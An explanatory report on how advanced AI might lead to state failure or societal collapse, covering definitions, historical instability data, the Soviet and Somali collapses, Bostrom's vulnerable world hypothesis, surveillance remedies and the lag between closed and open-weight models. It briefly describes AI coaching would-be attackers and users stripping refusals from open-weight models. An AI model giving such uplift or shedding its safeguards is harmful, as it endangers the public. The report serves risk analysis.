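# How advanced AI could cause societal collapse or state failure, and how credible the scenarios are

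## What state failure and societal collapse mean, and how they have happened

Some writers argue that advanced artificial intelligence could leave governments unable to govern, or even break up societies. Some fear that it could give too many people access to weapons, others that it could slowly erode tax revenue and public trust. *AI and Leviathan* (2023), an essay by Samuel Hammond for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes the United States of the 2040s as a failed state apart from scattered self-governing districts. In this scenario, the army is busy with secession movements and a lawless countryside, and few people without private guards leave the cities except to travel between secure zones.

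Hammond offers that picture as informed speculation, but states do fail, and researchers have spent decades studying how and how often. Their findings are a natural starting point, as long as the terms are used consistently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) criticizes public debate for tending to group together mass death, the collapse of states and human extinction, although these differ in what causes them, what survives and whether anyone can recover.

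### Five outcomes

| Outcome | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Costly disaster | Heavy loss of life or property, with a government still able to lead the repair | Hurricane Katrina, 2005 |
| Change of regime | New rulers, or new rules for choosing them, while police, courts and tax offices carry on | Chile, 1973 |
| State failure | A government's loss of the ability to enforce order, collect revenue and provide basic services across its territory | Somalia, 1991 |
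| Societal collapse | A rapid, lasting loss of a society's political order, economic complexity and often population, wider than the fall of a government | The western Roman Empire, fifth century |
| Extinction | No living human beings | None |

Distinguishing a change of regime from a failed state requires a definition of a state. The usual one comes from the German sociologist Max Weber, whose 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation* defines a state as the group that successfully claims to be the only rightful user of physical force in a particular territory. He defined the state by its use of force because he thought no list of aims could define it. By this definition, Chile had a change of regime in 1973, when the army overthrew President Allende and took over the monopoly on force within a day. Somalia's state failed in early 1991, when no group took over that monopoly in Mogadishu.

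Weber's definition gives an observer little to measure. Rotberg's *Failed States, Collapsed States, Weak States* offers something closer to a checklist. He argues that states exist to deliver what he calls political goods, which he ranks in this order: security, courts and enforceable law, political participation, and then health care, schools, roads and a working currency. Strong states do well on all of these and weak states on some. Failed states do badly on most, but not necessarily all, because security counts for so much. His most practical suggestion is to ask how much of the country the government really controls, "especially after dark".

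Two of Rotberg's qualifications matter for AI scenarios. First, he identifies a failed state by enduring violence against the government, whatever its intensity, so a single terrible attack wouldn't count. Second, public order is weak evidence that a state is strong. He describes autocracies that look strong and keep order but let their people starve, with North Korea as the extreme case. His scheme is less useful here in counting free political participation among the goods a state provides, because that makes every dictatorship a weak state more or less by definition. The narrower test in the table (order, revenue, services) covers only state capacity, meaning a government's practical ability to carry out its decisions.

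Societal collapse needs a threshold of a different size. Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper on whether some inventions would wreck any civilisation that polices itself as loosely as ours does, set one for what he calls "civilizational devastation". It covers any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts for more than a decade. Fifteen per cent is about 1.2 billion people today. The Second World War killed roughly 3 per cent of the people then alive. (Forecasting surveys often draw their line at a tenth of humanity.)

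Hammond's scenario for the United States would probably fall short of Bostrom's threshold for civilisational devastation. The country has about 4 per cent of the world's people and about a quarter of its output, so even if it collapsed completely, global losses would stay below both of Bostrom's limits unless the damage spread. A reader can therefore find the failure of one large state plausible without thinking civilisational devastation is plausible too. Doubts about devastation also do not make a state's failure less serious for the people who live there.

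Extinction is a further step beyond collapse. People live in scattered places and depend on infrastructure to very different degrees, so anyone arguing that extinction would follow has to explain what kills the survivors after institutions have gone. Sienicki and Sienicki write that global disruption does not imply civilisational collapse, and that collapse does not imply extinction. They also distinguish a long collapse from a permanent one, since a society might recover after centuries. Their list includes one outcome missing from the table, in which people survive and perhaps prosper but permanently lose their influence over where civilisation goes.

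### What came before past failures

The best-known statistical work on the subject comes from a CIA-funded group of academics, first called the State Failure Task Force and later the Political Instability Task Force. *State Failure Task Force Report* (Goldstone, Gurr and colleagues, 2000) presented the group's third round of findings. The later name is more accurate, because most of what the group counts is not state failure as defined above.

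*A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) lists 141 episodes of instability between 1955 and 2003 in countries with more than 500,000 people. An episode could be a civil war with at least 1,000 deaths, a genocide or political mass killing, or an "adverse regime change". That last category includes radical revolutions and coups against democracies, as well as the collapse of central authority. The paper's examples of such collapse are Somalia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo in the early 1990s. Episodes began in only 1.9 per cent of some 7,500 country-years.

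Events this rare are hard to study, so the group borrowed a method from medicine, where researchers compare people who have a disease with similar people who don't. It took the 117 onsets with usable data and compared each with three countries from the same region that had stayed stable around the same date, using data from two years before the onset. The group then searched a long list of variables for the few that best distinguished the countries that became unstable from those that didn't. It repeated the analysis with three different sets of comparison countries to check that the results didn't depend on which ones were chosen.

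The model needed only four variables, and regime type was by far the strongest. With the other variables equal, the odds of instability were about 37 times higher in partial democracies with factionalism than in full autocracies, though the exact multiple is very uncertain (the 95 per cent interval runs from about 13 to 101). Partial democracies with factionalism hold competitive elections, but rival blocs treat politics as winner-take-all. One of the paper's examples is Venezuela in the early 2000s. Partial autocracies and partial democracies without factionalism had odds about six times higher than full autocracies. Full democracies did not differ significantly from full autocracies.

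The other three predictors were high infant mortality, armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries, and state-led discrimination against a minority. A country at the 75th percentile of infant mortality had nearly seven times the odds of one at the 25th.

Income per head, economic growth, inflation, inequality, the share of young people and ethnic diversity added nothing significant once the four variables were in the model. Goldstone and colleagues concluded that institutions matter more than economic conditions. That slightly overstates the result, because infant mortality, one of the four, is a fair proxy for poverty and poor public services. Still, the result is a problem for any scenario in which mass unemployment leads directly to state failure. Anyone proposing such a scenario should explain how unemployment would first cause the political system to break down.

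The group's explanation is that nearly every state contains people with grievances and some means to rebel, but is far better armed than they are. Rebels therefore lose to a united and competent government and win where the elite has split. This is plausible for the period the data cover, but it depends on the state's military advantage, which several AI scenarios assume will shrink.

The model classified a little over 80 per cent of cases correctly, for both onsets and stable countries. In a harder test, the group used it to forecast each year from 1995 to 2004 using only earlier data. Of the 21 onsets, 18 occurred in countries that the model had placed in the riskiest fifth two years before. But the riskiest fifth also contained 233 country-years without an onset, so a warning was right about 7 per cent of the time. Even a decent test tends to produce many false alarms when the event it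 predicts is rare. Outside the riskiest fifth, the onset rate was about 0.3 per cent, so the model is much better at identifying countries that are likely to stay stable than at predicting where the next onset will occur.

Even that reassurance is now out of date. In *The Future is a Moving Target*, Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) reran the model on other periods and found that its predictive power peaked in 1995–2004, the same years as the original test, and was relatively poor afterwards. The Arab uprisings, which broke out in autocracies, account for only part of the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues concluded that the drivers of instability change over time, a finding that does not depend on any effect of AI.

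### How rarely rich democracies fail

Most AI scenarios concern rich democracies, and the historical record on these is reassuring but limited. The two clear cases in the list of 141 episodes are France in June 1958, when the Fourth Republic gave way to Charles de Gaulle during an army revolt over Algeria, and the United Kingdom from 1971 to 1982, listed for the conflict in Northern Ireland. Greece in 1967 and Israel from 1987 might also count, depending on how rich a country has to be. None of these governments lost the ability to tax and administer most of its territory, so none failed by the stricter definition.

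The absence of outright state failure in rich democracies over those 49 years puts only a loose upper limit on their risk. If there were about twenty such countries, the record covers nearly a thousand country-years. Two onsets of instability in that time make an annual rate of about 0.2 per cent, roughly a tenth of the world average. For outright failure, having no cases gives a 95 per cent upper limit of about 0.3 per cent a year by the usual statistical rule, which compounds to almost 6 per cent over twenty years for a given country. The true figure is very likely much lower, but the record alone can't show that.

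The calculation also treats each country and year as an independent trial, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. These countries shared alliances and a long economic expansion, and no technology disrupted all of them at once. A shock common to all of them would test them in a way that none was tested during the period.

### Collapse on a larger scale

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the American anthropologist Joseph Tainter defined societal collapse as a rapid and substantial loss of complexity, in which a society ends up with fewer specialists, less central control, and less trade and information moving between its parts. His main cases were the western Roman Empire, the Classic Maya and the Chaco society of the American Southwest.

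Tainter's explanation is economic. Societies solve problems by adding complexity, such as officials, soldiers, irrigation works and record-keeping, all of which cost money. The early additions bring large returns, but later ones cost more and achieve less, until a society is spending heavily just to maintain itself and has no reserve left. A bad harvest or an invasion that it would once have absorbed is then enough to bring it down. By that point many of its people have stopped resisting the change. On Tainter's reading, some people in Rome's western provinces were better off once the empire could no longer collect taxes from them.

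The theory explains why similar shocks destroy one society and do little damage to another. Its weakness is that there is no agreed unit for measuring complexity or the return on it, and after a collapse it is easy to conclude that returns must have been falling. Its implications for AI are also ambiguous, because AI could raise the return on complexity by making administration less expensive, or lower it by producing large numbers of claims, filings and attacks.

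Tainter also thought that a single modern country could hardly collapse alone. Its neighbours would absorb it or prop it up, so the next collapse would have to be global. Three years after his book came out, two states broke down, and their cases help clarify what he meant by collapse.

### The Soviet Union and Somalia

In the late 1980s the Soviet Union had one of the largest armies in the world and a secret police with informers throughout the country, but it lacked money. Oil prices fell steeply in 1986, the government covered its deficits by printing roubles, and by 1991 the republics, especially Russia, were withholding taxes that the central budget depended on. The elite had also split. Boris Yeltsin, whom Russian voters elected president of their republic in June 1991, was building a centre of power in Moscow to rival Mikhail Gorbachev's.

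In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. During the three-day coup, commanders hesitated, elite units did not storm the Russian parliament building where Yeltsin was holding out, and some soldiers joined him. The Soviet state had enough force but could not get its own men to use it. On 1 December more than 90 per cent of Ukrainian voters chose independence, and by the end of the month the Soviet Union had dissolved. Goldstone and colleagues date the whole episode from August to December.

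Their list shows that civil wars followed within about three years in Georgia, Azerbaijan, Moldova, Tajikistan and Russia's own Chechnya. Across most of the territory, though, the republics already had ministries, police forces and tax offices, which kept working for the new states. The fifteen successor states took over the Soviet Union's functions, some much better than others.

Somalia had no such second layer. Mohamed Siad Barre took power in a coup in 1969 and came to rely on foreign aid for much of his government's income and on favoured clans for his officers. Civil war broke out in the north in May 1988, his forces bombarded the city of Hargeisa, and donors began to withdraw. As the money ran out, the army divided along clan lines. Barre fled Mogadishu in January 1991, and the rebels who had driven him out fought one another over who would succeed him. Famine followed in 1992. When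 Goldstone and colleagues closed their list in 2003, they still had no end date for the episode.

Somali society survived the collapse of the state. Traders kept trading, clan elders settled disputes, and the north-west declared itself the Republic of Somaliland and built its own government. Rotberg notes that private mobile-phone companies did better than the remaining state landlines, partly because no state interfered. Somalia is an example of state failure without societal collapse, and the closest modern precedent for the America that Hammond imagines.

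Two cases can't establish a rule, and the Soviet Union and Somalia had little else in common. But both governments ran short of revenue and had lost much of their claim to be obeyed. Both countries had plenty of weapons, but agreement about who commanded the people holding them broke down. Soviet soldiers would not fire for the plotters, and Somali soldiers were split among several leaders. An AI scenario that explains only how a government loses its money or weapons is therefore incomplete, because it must also explain how agreement about who commands the armed forces breaks down.

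### Four questions for every scenario

No case in this record involves advanced AI. The cases come from a world where attackers needed followers, governments needed many people to obey them, and crises usually moved slowly enough for officials to keep up. If AI changes those conditions, the old base rates could be too high or too low. The record is more useful for understanding how states fail, because a failing state has to lose order, revenue and services whatever the technology.

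Sienicki and Sienicki provide a way to examine that "somehow". Their October 2026 preprint is conceptual, with no new data and no probability estimates. It divides a route to catastrophe into an initiating failure, its spread, the failure of protective barriers and the loss of realistic options for recovery. They stress that evidence for one step is not evidence for the others. The whole route can be no more likely than its least likely step, given the steps before it. It would also be wrong to multiply the steps' probabilities as though they were independent, because a spreading blackout, for example, also cuts off communication with the people who would repair it.

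Their calculation includes the chance of recovery separately. If *p* is the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and *Q* is the chance of coming through it without human extinction or a permanent loss of civilisation's capacities or human control, then the chance of permanent ruin through catastrophe is *p*(1 − *Q*). With purely illustrative values of 10 per cent for *p* and 95 per cent for *Q*, that chance is 0.5 per cent. The chance of permanent ruin without a catastrophe, through a gradual loss of human control, must be added separately.

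This report uses the four steps as questions about each later scenario, but with state failure or societal collapse as the endpoint instead of permanent ruin.

1. What starts it? Someone may misuse an AI system, the system may malfunction, or an organisation may deploy it carelessly, and a safeguard against one of these may do nothing about another. The trigger need not be big. A small fault in a critical service can do more harm than a large one in an isolated system.

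2. How does it spread? Electricity supports communications, communications support deliveries and emergency services, and so on, but interdependence by itself doesn't prove that a failure will travel. In the Soviet Union the carrier was political. Each republic that defied the centre made it cheaper for the next to do the same.

3. Why do the safeguards fail? Backups that share a network, a supplier or a chain of command with the thing they protect can go down along with it. For a state the safeguards include police, soldiers, courts, financial reserves and allies, and a scenario has to explain what puts them out of action. A country can also keep its equipment and its experts and still lose the ability to get them to the right place.

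4. Why does recovery fail? The Soviet republics had governments ready to take over, while Somalia had armed factions, none of them able to win. Slow recovery is weak evidence of permanent loss, because failing to rebuild by a given date shows only that the disruption has been long. Anyone who claims that a society could never rebuild has to say what would go on stopping the survivors.

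## The argument that spreading dangerous capabilities makes societies ungovernable

Clan militias brought down the Somali government, and voters, officials and disobedient soldiers brought down the Soviet one. Each collapse took thousands of people, and the need for such numbers protects governments from a lone malcontent. The proliferation argument is that technology may remove this protection, because once dangerous AI capabilities are widely available, a few users are enough to cause a catastrophe or make a society ungovernable. The idea is older than today's AI systems, and its most careful version mentions AI only in passing.

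### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are somewhat harmful or have mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball yet, which he attributes to luck, and it cannot uninvent a technology.

Bostrom's main illustration starts in September 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction after reading that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine". A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough to make one.

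Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because persuading other physicists to stop publishing would have meant telling them why. If the US government had closed the physics departments, students would have wondered about the reason, and some would have guessed right. A ban on glass would probably have come only after a few cities had been destroyed, and there would still have been broken glass all over the country. In the optimistic version, states survive by using informers, police raids and on-the-spot executions. In the pessimistic version, law and order break down and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another bomb.

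From this Bostrom draws the vulnerable world hypothesis. If technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three parts:

- Limited preventive policing. States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
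- Limited global governance. The world has no dependable way to solve coordination problems when vital national security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motives. Most people and governments pursue money, power, status or comfort, but a few would help destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also describes several ways a world could be vulnerable.

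| Type | How devastation comes about | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual can carry it out | Easy nukes |
| 2a | Powerful actors, usually states, have strong incentives to use a devastating capability | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker safe |
| 2b | Very many people each gain a little by doing slight damage, and the damage adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
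| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and its users trigger it by accident | A physics experiment that turns the Earth into strange matter |

The proliferation argument concerns Type 1, which covers weapons that are extremely easy to make and do moderate harm, and weapons that are moderately easy to make and do extreme harm. Bostrom thinks most cities might survive if building a bomb took five semi-skilled people a year. If the same five people could make a germ in a year that kills billions from a single release, he would expect civilisation to last only a few years.

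### Recipes for ruin

The easy nukes scenario is fictional, so it can't show that the real urn contains a black ball. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen accepts this but doesn't find it reassuring. He uses "recipes for ruin" to mean simple, easily executed and immensely destructive procedures that governments could hardly control. He gives no working example from Earth. Finding one would be the best evidence for the hypothesis, but he thinks scientists should resist the temptation to look.

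Nielsen argues instead that people would be unlikely to see such a recipe coming. Admiral William Leahy, a senior adviser to the US president during the Second World War, was sure the atomic bomb would never go off, even though he had taught physics and chemistry and knew explosives well. Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would barely know what fire was. But magnesium burns hot enough to break up carbon dioxide and use its oxygen, so anyone with a little oxygen and a strong spark could set the deserts alight. Only a society that understood chemistry well could start that fire or know to worry about it.

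One objection is that if ruin were so easy to cause, it would already have happened by chance. Nielsen answers that only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter have arisen by chance, while someone who understands the chemistry can deliberately make the dangerous ones. If he is right, the lack of disaster so far is weak evidence about what a directed search would find, and AI that speeds up science would also speed up that search.

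He calls the rival view the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that it is extremely unlikely that any set of capabilities will make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic condition. He sees a range of positions between the two. He adds that which view is right doesn't depend only on the laws of physics. For example, whether a germ can cause a pandemic depends on which antibodies people's immune systems can make, so vaccination could reduce a catastrophic pandemic to a small outbreak.

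### Ability without the training

AI matters to this argument because it could replace skill. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, observes in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that large-scale murder takes both motive and ability, and that the two may even be negatively correlated. A person who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined character, a promising career and a lot to lose. The years of training screen out most people who would want to release one.

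There have been exceptions. Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly twenty years. The biodefence researcher Bruce Ivins seems to have been behind the anthrax letters of 2001, and the Aum Shinrikyo cult killed 14 people with sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. None of them used a contagious agent, which Amodei attributes to a lack of ability.

He fears that a capable AI could coach an angry person of average ability through such a project over weeks or months, much as a support technician talks a customer through fixing a computer. That person would then have a virologist's ability but none of the traits that usually come with it. This goes further than claiming that AI will make more people capable, because it implies that the newly capable will on average be more dangerous than the experts.

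### Weaker states with more to contain

The argument so far assumes that governments will be functioning well enough to respond. Mustafa Suleyman, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind and chief executive of Microsoft AI, is less sure of this in *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar. In an extract that Rowe published as *FROM THE PAGE* (2025), Suleyman defines containment as the ability to control, limit and if necessary close down a technology at any stage of its development or use. A review by Khooshabeh and Underwood, also titled *The Coming Wave* (2025), lists four features that Suleyman thinks make AI and synthetic biology hard to contain: they have very many uses, improve very fast, give small actors outsized effects, and increasingly act on their own.

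SuperSummary's study guide to *The Coming Wave* describes what Suleyman calls the grand bargain, in which citizens let the state centralise law enforcement and military force, and the state in return keeps the peace and makes prosperity possible. The book's political claim is that technologies that spread destructive power, misinformation and unemployment would leave the state less able to keep its side of the bargain when it had more threats to contain.

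Suleyman's spiral could supply the step from attacks to state failure that Bostrom's argument lacks. A government that can't protect people may lose their obedience and their taxes, which would make it even less able to protect them. But history gives reasons to doubt this. The United Kingdom kept taxing and administering Northern Ireland through more than a decade of bombings. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government gained powers and a new security department. Frightened citizens often want the state to do more, at least at first, so the spiral would happen only if attacks continued after the government had held its extra powers for some time.

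### The argument as arithmetic

All these writers share a core that comes down to one multiplication:

**successful attacks per year = people with access × share who try in a year × chance that an attempt succeeds**

Suppose, as an invented example, that 10,000 people can carry out a mass attack, each has a one in 10 million chance of trying in a given year, and each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success. The expected number of successes is 0.00001 a year, or one every 100,000 years. Now suppose AI gives the same ability to 100 million people and nothing else changes. An average of ten people try each year, and the expected number of successes rises to 0.1 a year. Over ten years, the expected number is one, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − *e*⁻¹, or about 63 per cent.

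The whole increase in the example comes from multiplying access by 10,000, and nobody has become more violent or more competent, so this part of the argument attracts the most direct criticism.

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that destructive power is spreading in this way. People in technology often say that individuals and small groups can do more and more damage with guns, bombs, germs or hacking, but Hanson has yet to see a data series showing this trend for any of them. He cites the technology writer Kevin Kelly's remark that a person working alone can't kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, then a colleague of Bostrom's, who had plotted an index of the theoretical lethality of weapons. The index rises steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 and a nuclear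 weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

Kelly's claim holds up better than one might expect. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot killed 149 other people by flying his airliner into a mountain, but in 2003 an arsonist on the Daegu subway in South Korea killed 192 with fire, a weapon available to anyone in the ancient world. Lethality per dollar is less reassuring because, as one of Hanson's readers pointed out, someone who steals a weapon doesn't pay to develop it. More importantly, a record of past damage would not show a sudden jump until after it had happened. Hanson's objection therefore works well against people who say the world is already becoming more vulnerable, but is weaker against Bostrom, who accepts that there has been no black ball so far.

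The share of capable people who would try is just as uncertain. Amodei says the best objection to his own argument is that people who could use AI for mass killing may not want to. A germ may infect its maker, is hard to aim, and doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people. Months of careful work may also take more patience than most disturbed individuals have. Amodei considers this weak protection, because motives change and organised terrorists can be very patient. Even so, he thinks an attack is unlikely to come immediately once one becomes widely possible. He expects the risk to add up across millions of people over a few years, but gives no figures.

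Other sceptics dispute the assumed chance of success. Amodei reports that they first said AI models offered nothing beyond a Google search, and later that models could explain theory but couldn't help anyone obtain a weapon. He disagrees with both claims, but the example above favours the argument by using the same success rate for 100 million ordinary people as for 10,000 experts.

The table shows how much each dispute changes the answer. Each row changes one input from the 100-million case. All the values are invented except Bostrom's "one in a million".

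| Change to the example | Successes per year | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 63% |
| Hanson: destructive power has not spread, so 10,000 people have access | 0.00001 | 0.01% |
| Amodei's best objection: one in a billion tries | 0.001 | 1% |
| Sceptics about practical help: one attempt in 10,000 succeeds | 0.001 | 1% |
| Bostrom's residual of one in a million, all trying every year | 1 | Over 99.9% |
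| The same residual, each person trying once in fifty years | 0.02 | 18% |

The last two rows show how easily the formula can mislead. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. That is a number of people, but the formula uses attempts per year, and confusing the two multiplies the answer by fifty here. Nobody has measured any of the inputs for a weapon that doesn't yet exist, so reasonable people can get almost any result.

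### What the formula takes for granted

The alarming version of the calculation depends on four assumptions: a cheap means of mass harm exists, some of the people who have it want to use it, defences don't catch up, and one success is enough.

An average success rate does not capture uncertainty about whether a cheap method of mass destruction exists at all. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a method exists and works in one attempt out of ten, and a 90 per cent chance that none exists. With ten attempts a year, the expected number of successes is 0.1 a year, the same as if each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success. But the chance of at least one success within ten years is about 10 per cent instead of 63, because there is a 90 per cent chance that no attempt can succeed. The 63 per cent figure assumes that a working method exists.

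The best supported of the four claims is that some people want to kill on a large scale. Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. The number of such people may matter less than the formula suggests, at least while the weapon's power is unknown. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. He reasons that devastating civilisation could take one attacker, hundreds, or many thousands, and he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving the number of attackers reduces it by only about a third of an order of magnitude. If the range spans three to six orders of magnitude, halving makes the difference between disaster and survival in roughly 5 to 10 per cent of cases.

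Whether defences catch up depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning how easy it is to attack compared with defending at similar effort, which varies by weapon. Amodei is pessimistic about biology, where a germ spreads by itself while people have to organise vaccination, and somewhat more hopeful about computer security. The formula holds the chance of success constant for ten years, although police, manufacturers and doctors would presumably learn something from the first few attempts.

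For state failure, the weakest assumption is that one successful attack is enough. The sarin attack killed 14 people and did not threaten the Japanese state. Even an easily made nuclear bomb destroys one city at a time, and Bostrom's scenario requires hundreds of separate attackers. If a state can survive several attacks, the risk is much lower. With one success expected in ten years, the chance of at least three in that period is about 8 per cent, and the chance of at least five is about 0.4 per cent. The main exception is a highly lethal germ that spreads from a single release.

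These figures treat attacks as independent, which they might not be. Bostrom expects the first use of an easy bomb to give other people the idea, so successful attacks could come in clusters. The claim about ungovernability depends on repeated attacks. In the easy-nukes scenario, order breaks down because anybody could attack again next week, and no government can credibly promise that they won't. Losing a city would be a terrible disaster, but a state becomes ungovernable only if attacks continue faster than it can find ways to stop them.

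### Collapse without an attacker

The formula leaves out disasters that nobody intended. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, David Manheim argues that civilisation could collapse without drawing a black ball, because white and grey ones accumulate. Technologies come to depend on one another, and firms prefer efficiency to spare capacity. He suggests that if this continues indefinitely, a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes close to certain.

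His simplest model is a system that fails if any one of its parts fails. If part *i* fails with probability *Fᵢ*, the chance that the whole system fails is 1 − (1 − *F*₁)(1 − *F*₂)…(1 − *Fₙ*). With a hundred parts that each have a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year, the system has about a 63 per cent chance of failing that year. This matches the attack example because in both cases many small chances add up to one expected event.

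Manheim argues that the backups in real systems wouldn't help, for two reasons. First, suppliers that seem separate can share a hidden dependency. When the 2011 tsunami shut a single factory in Japan, car companies discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from it. Second, societies can't easily go back to older methods once they have scrapped the equipment and the workers who knew how to use it have left. He adds that moderate spending on reliability makes failures rarer, which gives a system time to grow far more complicated before the first serious failure.

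Manheim's case for growing fragility rests on three assumptions. New technology must keep making at least one critical system, such as farming or transport, more efficient but less resilient. Resources must not become so abundant that resilience is easy to maintain, and some weak points must stay hard to spot. He says the hypothesis fails if any of these is false. For collapse to follow, essential systems must also have no simpler replacement, failures must be rare enough for complexity to build up, and those failures must spread or strike many systems at once. He calls these further conditions uncertain but plausible. He also concedes that computer networks are resilient because engineers designed them to be. His evidence is rather thin for so large a conclusion. In his examples, carmakers went without a few colours for a time and carried on, and a customer-database outage was brief. These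 cases show that hidden dependencies exist, but not that they are growing towards a complete collapse. The hypothesis also has no timescale on which anyone could test it.

If Manheim is right, though, searching for dangerous people would not reduce this kind of risk. He recommends limits on technological development, international governance and research into technologies that make systems more resilient. Bostrom also proposes the first two, but the resilience research would be worth doing even if there were no apocalyptic residual.

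### Surveillance as the remedy

Bostrom considers four ways out of a vulnerable world: restricting technology, changing people's motives, preventive policing and global governance. He thinks that stopping technology altogether would itself be a catastrophe, and that changing motives would help only slightly with Type 1, because a few remaining attackers might be enough. He is left with policing and global governance as a general solution.

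Bostrom illustrates extreme policing with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, and AI interprets the recordings as they arrive. If something looks suspicious, an officer at a monitoring station watches the feed and can send a police unit or a drone. Bostrom calculates that monitoring the whole world, at about $140 per person per year, would cost less than 1 per cent of world output.

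The invented example shows why Bostrom wants so much. To bring 0.1 successes a year back down to 0.00001, the police would have to stop 9,999 of every 10,000 attempts that would otherwise succeed. They would also have to find ten plotters a year among 100 million people. A system that flagged only one innocent person in a thousand would produce 100,000 false suspects, or 10,000 for each plotter. Bostrom imagines that after the loss of a few great cities, the public might accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Even that ratio would require a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000.

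Timing is also a problem, because a surveillance system takes years to build, while a vulnerability could open within days if a blogger explained how to misuse a new laboratory result. Bostrom therefore discusses building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He admits that this would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", and suggests technical safeguards, such as requiring several independent bodies to approve any use of the system. He doesn't claim that such safeguards would work in practice, or that the benefits of surveillance outweigh its dangers overall.

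Amodei shares much of Bostrom's fear of small groups but thinks democracies should never use domestic mass surveillance. He is more worried about governments and other powerful actors using AI to seize power than about lone attackers. Autocrats have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse, as Soviet soldiers did in August 1991. Automated surveillance and weapons would remove that limit, and a state could then never fail because nobody would be able to disobey it.

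Policing within one country wouldn't be enough if a weapon made anywhere could kill people everywhere. Bostrom compares a country that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps out of respect for privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. Other countries would have grounds for complaint, he writes, but making it comply would require effective global governance. But a world government strong enough to do that would be a single point of failure, and a bad one might never allow an alternative. Hanson complains on Overcoming Bias that Bostrom looks for new benefits of governance without looking equally hard for new dangers. He is right that this leaves the comparison unfinished, because an unlikely disaster that more surveillance would prevent has to be weighed against the unlikely disasters it would cause.

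Suleyman faces the same choice. According to Diplomatic Courier's *Keeping AIs in Their Box*, he thinks society can halt technological progress, let it run, or contain it, and he chooses containment. Penguin's page on his co-author, *Michael Bhaskar*, describes their book's dilemma as between the harms of unchecked openness and those of overbearing surveillance, with a "narrow path between catastrophe and dystopia". Suleyman relies mainly on stronger nation-states to find that path. Khooshabeh and Underwood, who work for the US Army, object that if almost anyone can eventually use American or Chinese advances, no country can contain those advances alone. They propose that states give up some sovereignty in order to cooperate.

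How much surveillance is needed depends on the weapon. Near-perfect surveillance seems necessary only if the materials are widely available, defences are ineffective, and a single successful attack, or a rapid series of them, would be ruinous. If any of these conditions doesn't hold, less intrusive measures can help a lot. Bostrom himself suggests that a few closely monitored companies could supply synthetic DNA, so that people wouldn't need their own machines to make it. Filters on AI models can limit how many people get dangerous help. Amodei says that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons add close to 5 per cent to the cost of running some of its models, and he worries that competitors will drop theirs to save money. Nielsen would make safety profitable, possibly through a tax on dangerous AI, so that protection didn't depend on companies' goodwill.

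## How fast capabilities spread and how fast defences follow

Filters like Anthropic's work only while the company controls the model. Companies usually run their frontier models (the most capable at the time) on their own computers, so they can watch for misuse and ban users. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, and run a private copy. The developer can't monitor or withdraw that copy, and users can often remove its refusals.

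Dangerous capabilities have so far tended to appear first in closed frontier models and some months later in open-weight models. Software companies, hospitals and health ministries can use those months to work on defences. The spread may do little harm if they finish in time, but otherwise attackers will have the capability for a while before most of their targets can cope with it. Most of the scenarios about small groups depend on how long that period lasts.

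### The lag between closed and open models

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. That gap is larger than it may sound, because 8 points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released more than eight months apart.

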